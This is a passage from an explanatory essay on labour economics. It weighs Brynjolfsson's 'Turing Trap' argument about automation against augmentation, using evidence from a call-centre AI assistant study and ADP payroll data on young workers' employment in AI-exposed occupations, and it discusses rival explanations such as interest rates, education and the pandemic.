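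Companies can already deduct training as generously as software (last row of the table). This matters for Brynjolfsson's training proposal because it means the tax code does not explain why companies provide too little training. The risk of losing trained staff to a competitor is a better explanation.

Brynjolfsson repeated his argument in an August 2026 Washington Post interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*. He said that tax policy was "very skewed toward favoring capital versus labor" and that the federal government was in effect guiding managers to replace workers with machines. The estimated tax rates support the first claim, but the factory evidence makes the second doubtful, at least for the machines companies have bought so far.

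### When automating one job helps another worker

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, reject the choice Brynjolfsson poses between automation and augmentation. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), they reply that the two "are not polar opposites", because automating one person's task can make another person's work more valuable. They develop the argument in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023), where they question whether new goals for AI researchers would help workers.

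They give the example of London's taxi drivers, most of whom used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phone maps now do that part of the job, and taxi drivers' pay has fallen. But the same maps let people without the training drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. Many drive part-time, so the growth in work is smaller than the growth in drivers.

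Their formal model has the same structure. A job consists of one task that needs a rare skill and another that anyone can do. In an example with invented numbers, a skilled worker does the whole job and earns $100 a day, while two other workers earn $80 each elsewhere. AI then takes over the skilled task. All three workers can spend the day on the task anyone can do, and each produces $160 worth of goods using $72 worth of AI. If employers compete for workers, each worker gets the remaining $88.

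| Daily pay | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | $100 | $88 |
| Each of the others | $80 | $88 |
| All three together | $260 | $264 |

Two workers gain, one loses, and pay becomes equal. If everyone had started with the rare skill, everyone would have lost, and the three economists accept that this would be a Turing Trap. The result also depends on the price of AI. If its owner charged $80 instead of $72, pay would drop to $80 and the two unskilled workers would gain nothing. The economists leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to charge that much.

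They also argue that augmentation can increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things that no person could do but mainly helped educated, well-paid people, much as the 2003 task theory would suggest. This seriously challenges the expectation that augmentation will help workers in general.

Brynjolfsson partly anticipated the objection in footnote 49 of his essay, where he concedes that telling complements from substitutes "can be trickier in practice" than in theory. For that reason he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies. The objection therefore weakens his plan for new benchmarks much more than his plan for taxes. It also does not refute his point about bargaining power. Drivers used to own their knowledge of the streets, but companies now own software that contains it, and although more people can do the work, each is easier to replace.

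In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) try to say more exactly which technologies help workers. Of the five types they identify, only the type that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*. The three economists blame the shortage of pro-worker AI on poor incentives, a tendency to continue along established paths and a widespread ideology in favour of automation. They propose nine kinds of policy, including tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise. Such rights would directly address Brynjolfsson's worry by giving the furnace technician a claim on the program that contains her method.

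Joshua Gans, one of the Toronto economists, wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he shared the wish for more equal outcomes but still did not know what "pro-worker AI" meant. ITIF, a Washington think tank, objected on different grounds in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). Acemoglu and his co-authors had warned that robots could devalue electricians' skill at installing cables even if cheaper installation greatly increased demand. ITIF replied that the proper test is the effect on society as a whole. Brynjolfsson agrees that automation can make society richer but disagrees with ITIF over whether the electricians would have enough power left to claim a share.

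### Imitation after language models

Part of Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation was that it is often easier to build. He argued that engineers can more easily make a machine that does something no person can, such as seeing X-rays or scanning billions of web pages, than one that matches people at comforting a baby or picking the ripest blueberry.

OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in text that people have written, so it begins by imitating them. This method produced a single program that could draft letters, summarise reports and write code. For work that people do in writing, imitation turned out to be the easier approach. Brynjolfsson's claim still holds for physical tasks such as handling babies and blueberries, because robots remain clumsy.

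The change makes his hopes harder to realise and his fears more plausible. If imitating human work is cheap, managers have a reason to replace people even under a neutral tax code. Language models have also moved a great deal of written knowledge into systems that a few companies control, although anyone can download some of the better models.

But the way engineers train a program does not determine how people will use it. Brookings describes a British landscaper who wrote badly and whose mentor set up OpenAI's software to help him. It turned "Sally I am starts work at yours monday from dave" into a polite, correctly punctuated email. The program was imitating a skill that millions of people have, and it let him write emails he could not have written before.

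## What call-centre and payroll data show, 2023 to 2026

Brynjolfsson published "The Turing Trap" before many employers had tried a language model. He has since worked on two large studies of how AI affects workers. In a call centre, an AI assistant made inexperienced workers much more productive. American payroll records show that employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, where current AI could do, or is already doing, the most work.

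### An assistant for support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American firms by text chat. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what had gone wrong.

The company gave some of its agents an assistant that used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The program monitored each chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which only the agent could see. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

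The rollout took place mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access in different months. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not, using the equation

y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. The term δ_t removes changes that affected everybody, such as tax season, α_i removes lasting differences between agents, and X_it allows for months of experience. AI_it is 1 if the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β measures the gain from having it. The last term, ε_it, is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

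With the AI assistant, agents solved an estimated 0.30 more problems an hour, a gain of 15% on the earlier average of 1.97. Without adjustments for each agent's ability and experience, the estimated gain would have been 24%, partly because the agents who got the assistant were already better than the rest. The average gain reported in the 2023 draft was 14%.

The gain depended heavily on skill. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats an hour but resolved a slightly smaller share of them. Less experienced agents also gained more. Those with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. By contrast, earlier computers had mostly helped educated, highly skilled workers.

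By Brynjolfsson's definition, this is augmentation of non-routine work, such as diagnosing a vaguely described fault or calming an angry customer. The assistant's makers trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Less skilled agents then began to write more like the best ones, although the economists call the evidence for this only suggestive.

Some agents also seem to have learned from the program. When it crashed, those who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before the rollout. Crashes were rare, so the estimate is imprecise. With the program in use, customers were more polite, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%.

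### From helping agents to replacing them

The same approach could later replace the agents. Once a company has trained a program on its best agents' chats, it keeps a copy of their skill when they leave, much like the furnace technician's method in the previous section. A better program could answer the customers itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that firms might develop "more powerful AI systems that replace labor altogether". They also suggested that companies may need to reward agents whose chats train the software.

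The economists estimate that even the existing assistant would let the company handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Jobs would fall by less, or rise, if shorter waits led customers to ask for more help. The economists could not observe pay or total hiring, so they could not tell how the number of jobs changed.

Results at other companies may also differ. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with Alibaba's customer-service staff. AI improved service conversations but did not solve more customer problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

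Worldwide call-centre employment has since fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all in the last two years. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but it has fallen behind since the release of ChatGPT.

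In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines, where most of the agents in the study worked, is an exception so far. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. The industry includes much besides call centres, and it may be gaining work that rich countries are giving up. The timing of the 5.3% fall in Revelio's data fits replacement by AI but does not prove it, and a fall of that size over almost three years is modest for work that suits language models so well.

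### Six facts from payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks beyond one industry, using records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Large firms and AI-exposed occupations are overrepresented.

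The economists measured exposure in two main ways. First, they used ratings, produced with GPT-4, of how far a language model could do each task in O*NET, the government database behind the 2018 scores, to sort occupations into five groups from least to most exposed. Second, they used the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people actually bring to Claude.

They report six facts:

| Finding | Main evidence |
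|---|---|
| AI has not caused widespread job losses | From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations |
| Young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind | Their employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers |
| The gap is growing | It was 15% in July 2025 |
| Employers are hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more | Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave, as have those in other jobs |
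| Declines follow uses of AI that replace human work | Young people's employment fell most where Claude's users hand over whole tasks |
| Pay has changed little | Base pay moved much less than employment |

The 19% comes from two changes in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds since November 2022. It fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89. Had their numbers grown as they did elsewhere, there would be 110:

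0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

More than half of the resulting 19% shortfall is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen. Workers over 25 show no comparable shortfall.

Earlier versions gave headline figures of 13% and then, in November 2025, 16%. These are not directly comparable with the 19%, because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. The economists now prefer the simpler comparison. They acknowledge that the model's results still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how they prepare the data. Brynjolfsson and Nela Richardson of ADP also run a public dashboard that tracks the figures (Lichtenberg, 2026, *It's not going away*).

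"The Turing Trap" is mostly about workers who lose their bargaining power when a machine can do their job. In the finding on hiring, the people who lose out never got the job, so they never had that bargaining power.

The finding on pay does not yet support the essay's prediction that workers would also earn less. Employers may be slow to change salaries, or two effects may cancel out, because AI can raise pay in an occupation by removing its simpler tasks and lower it by removing the expert ones. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in many of the exposed jobs.

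### Does it matter how people use AI?

The fifth finding comes closest to testing Brynjolfsson's theory. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as "automative" if Claude does the task for the user, such as writing a finished report, and "augmentative" if the user works on the task with Claude, such as by asking for comments on a draft.

The economists compared occupations by the amount of each kind of use and by overall use of Claude in a single calculation. They measured each in standard deviations, a unit based on how much occupations typically differ. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation had 9.8% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was 3.6% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40.

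In Claude data released in March 2025, augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment, but it was associated with gains of 2.4% for workers aged 41 to 49 and about 1.5% for those over 50. In data released between September 2025 and April 2026, the drop for the youngest was 8.4%, and the gains for workers over 40 were almost unchanged. A simpler comparison that ranks occupations by augmentation alone gave less clear results in the later data.

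Brynjolfsson would expect this pattern, and interest rates or remote work do not easily explain it. But the classification describes conversations rather than employers' decisions. A junior lawyer who has Claude write a whole summary may then have time for more valuable work, as the Toronto economists argued about automation in general. The gains for older workers are also small. In the March 2025 data, employment of people over 50 grew more slowly in occupations with more Claude use overall, which could cancel the gain from augmentation.

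Differences between states provide some further support. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least.

### The case against AI as the cause

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, they write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, some of which could explain the gap.

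The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. After all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3.

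Whether the economists should adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI replaces what students learn at university, graduates' jobs will suffer because of AI, and the adjustment will remove part of the effect the economists want to isolate. If the cause is something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. The evidence is mixed. Among occupations with few graduates, young people still did worse in those more exposed to AI, which education alone cannot explain. But employment fell overall in occupations with many graduates, and exposure made little difference there.

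The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of rising interest rates. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the trend began in 2022. US interest rates began to rise in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction, and that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked. The first reply is weaker than the table suggests, because the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

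Frank and colleagues made a broader objection in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). The payroll records also show a decline before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, then lost that entire gain by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 more points on the same measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were the end of a pandemic boom, employment should have stopped falling when it returned to its old level.

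That is a good argument that the boom does not explain everything, but it does not show that AI later became the cause. On these figures, the exposed occupations lost about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT appeared. If AI had started a new decline, one might expect the pace to change.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it is promising to study who adopts AI rather than which jobs are exposed to it. They warn, however, that adopters may differ from non-adopters to begin with, and that AI can also affect firms that do not use it.

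National surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is above 20 points in both. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference.

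Fairlie and Wu (2026) used another national survey in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* and found no unusual rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This does not directly contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts towards the gap in exposed occupations without being unemployed.

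Evidence from other countries is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment, which is similar to the American pattern. In November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

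### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI affects young and experienced workers differently because they have different kinds of knowledge. A new graduate mostly has codified knowledge, which people can learn from documents. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. If AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more valuable, employers will want fewer beginners but keep their experienced staff.

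To test this, the economists scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score relies mainly on the formal education a job requires, and the tacit score on required experience and on-the-job training. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, while older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. Only the result for older workers holds after adjusting for education, which is unsurprising because the codified score largely measures education.

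The call-centre study may be consistent with this explanation, even though its assistant picked up the tacit skill of the best agents and helped beginners most. That study measured how well people worked once they had the job, while the payroll study measures how many people have one. A company whose beginners learn faster may hire more of them, or may need fewer.

The call-centre study also suggests that experience may protect workers only for a time. Other employers could train programs to reproduce their best workers' tacit skill wherever the work leaves a detailed record, as it does in programming and much of law, though less so in electrical work and nursing.

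Brynjolfsson is nevertheless fairly optimistic about total employment. In his August 2026 Washington Post interview, which Slashdot quotes, he predicted that by 2030 AI would be "enormously more capable", productivity would grow faster and unemployment would look "unremarkable", within its historical range. He called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and warned that companies that do not hire beginners will lack experienced people later.

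This forecast is his own judgement, as the payroll paper makes no predictions. The paper's finding that total employment has held up covers less than four years, and the technology is still improving quickly. The historical range is also wide, from 2.5% to nearly 15% for American unemployment since 1948. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. When Fairlie and Wu included such people among recent graduates, the group's unemployment rate rose by almost two percentage points. The share of people in their early twenties who have a job would therefore be a better test of his worry about beginners than the unemployment rate he forecast.
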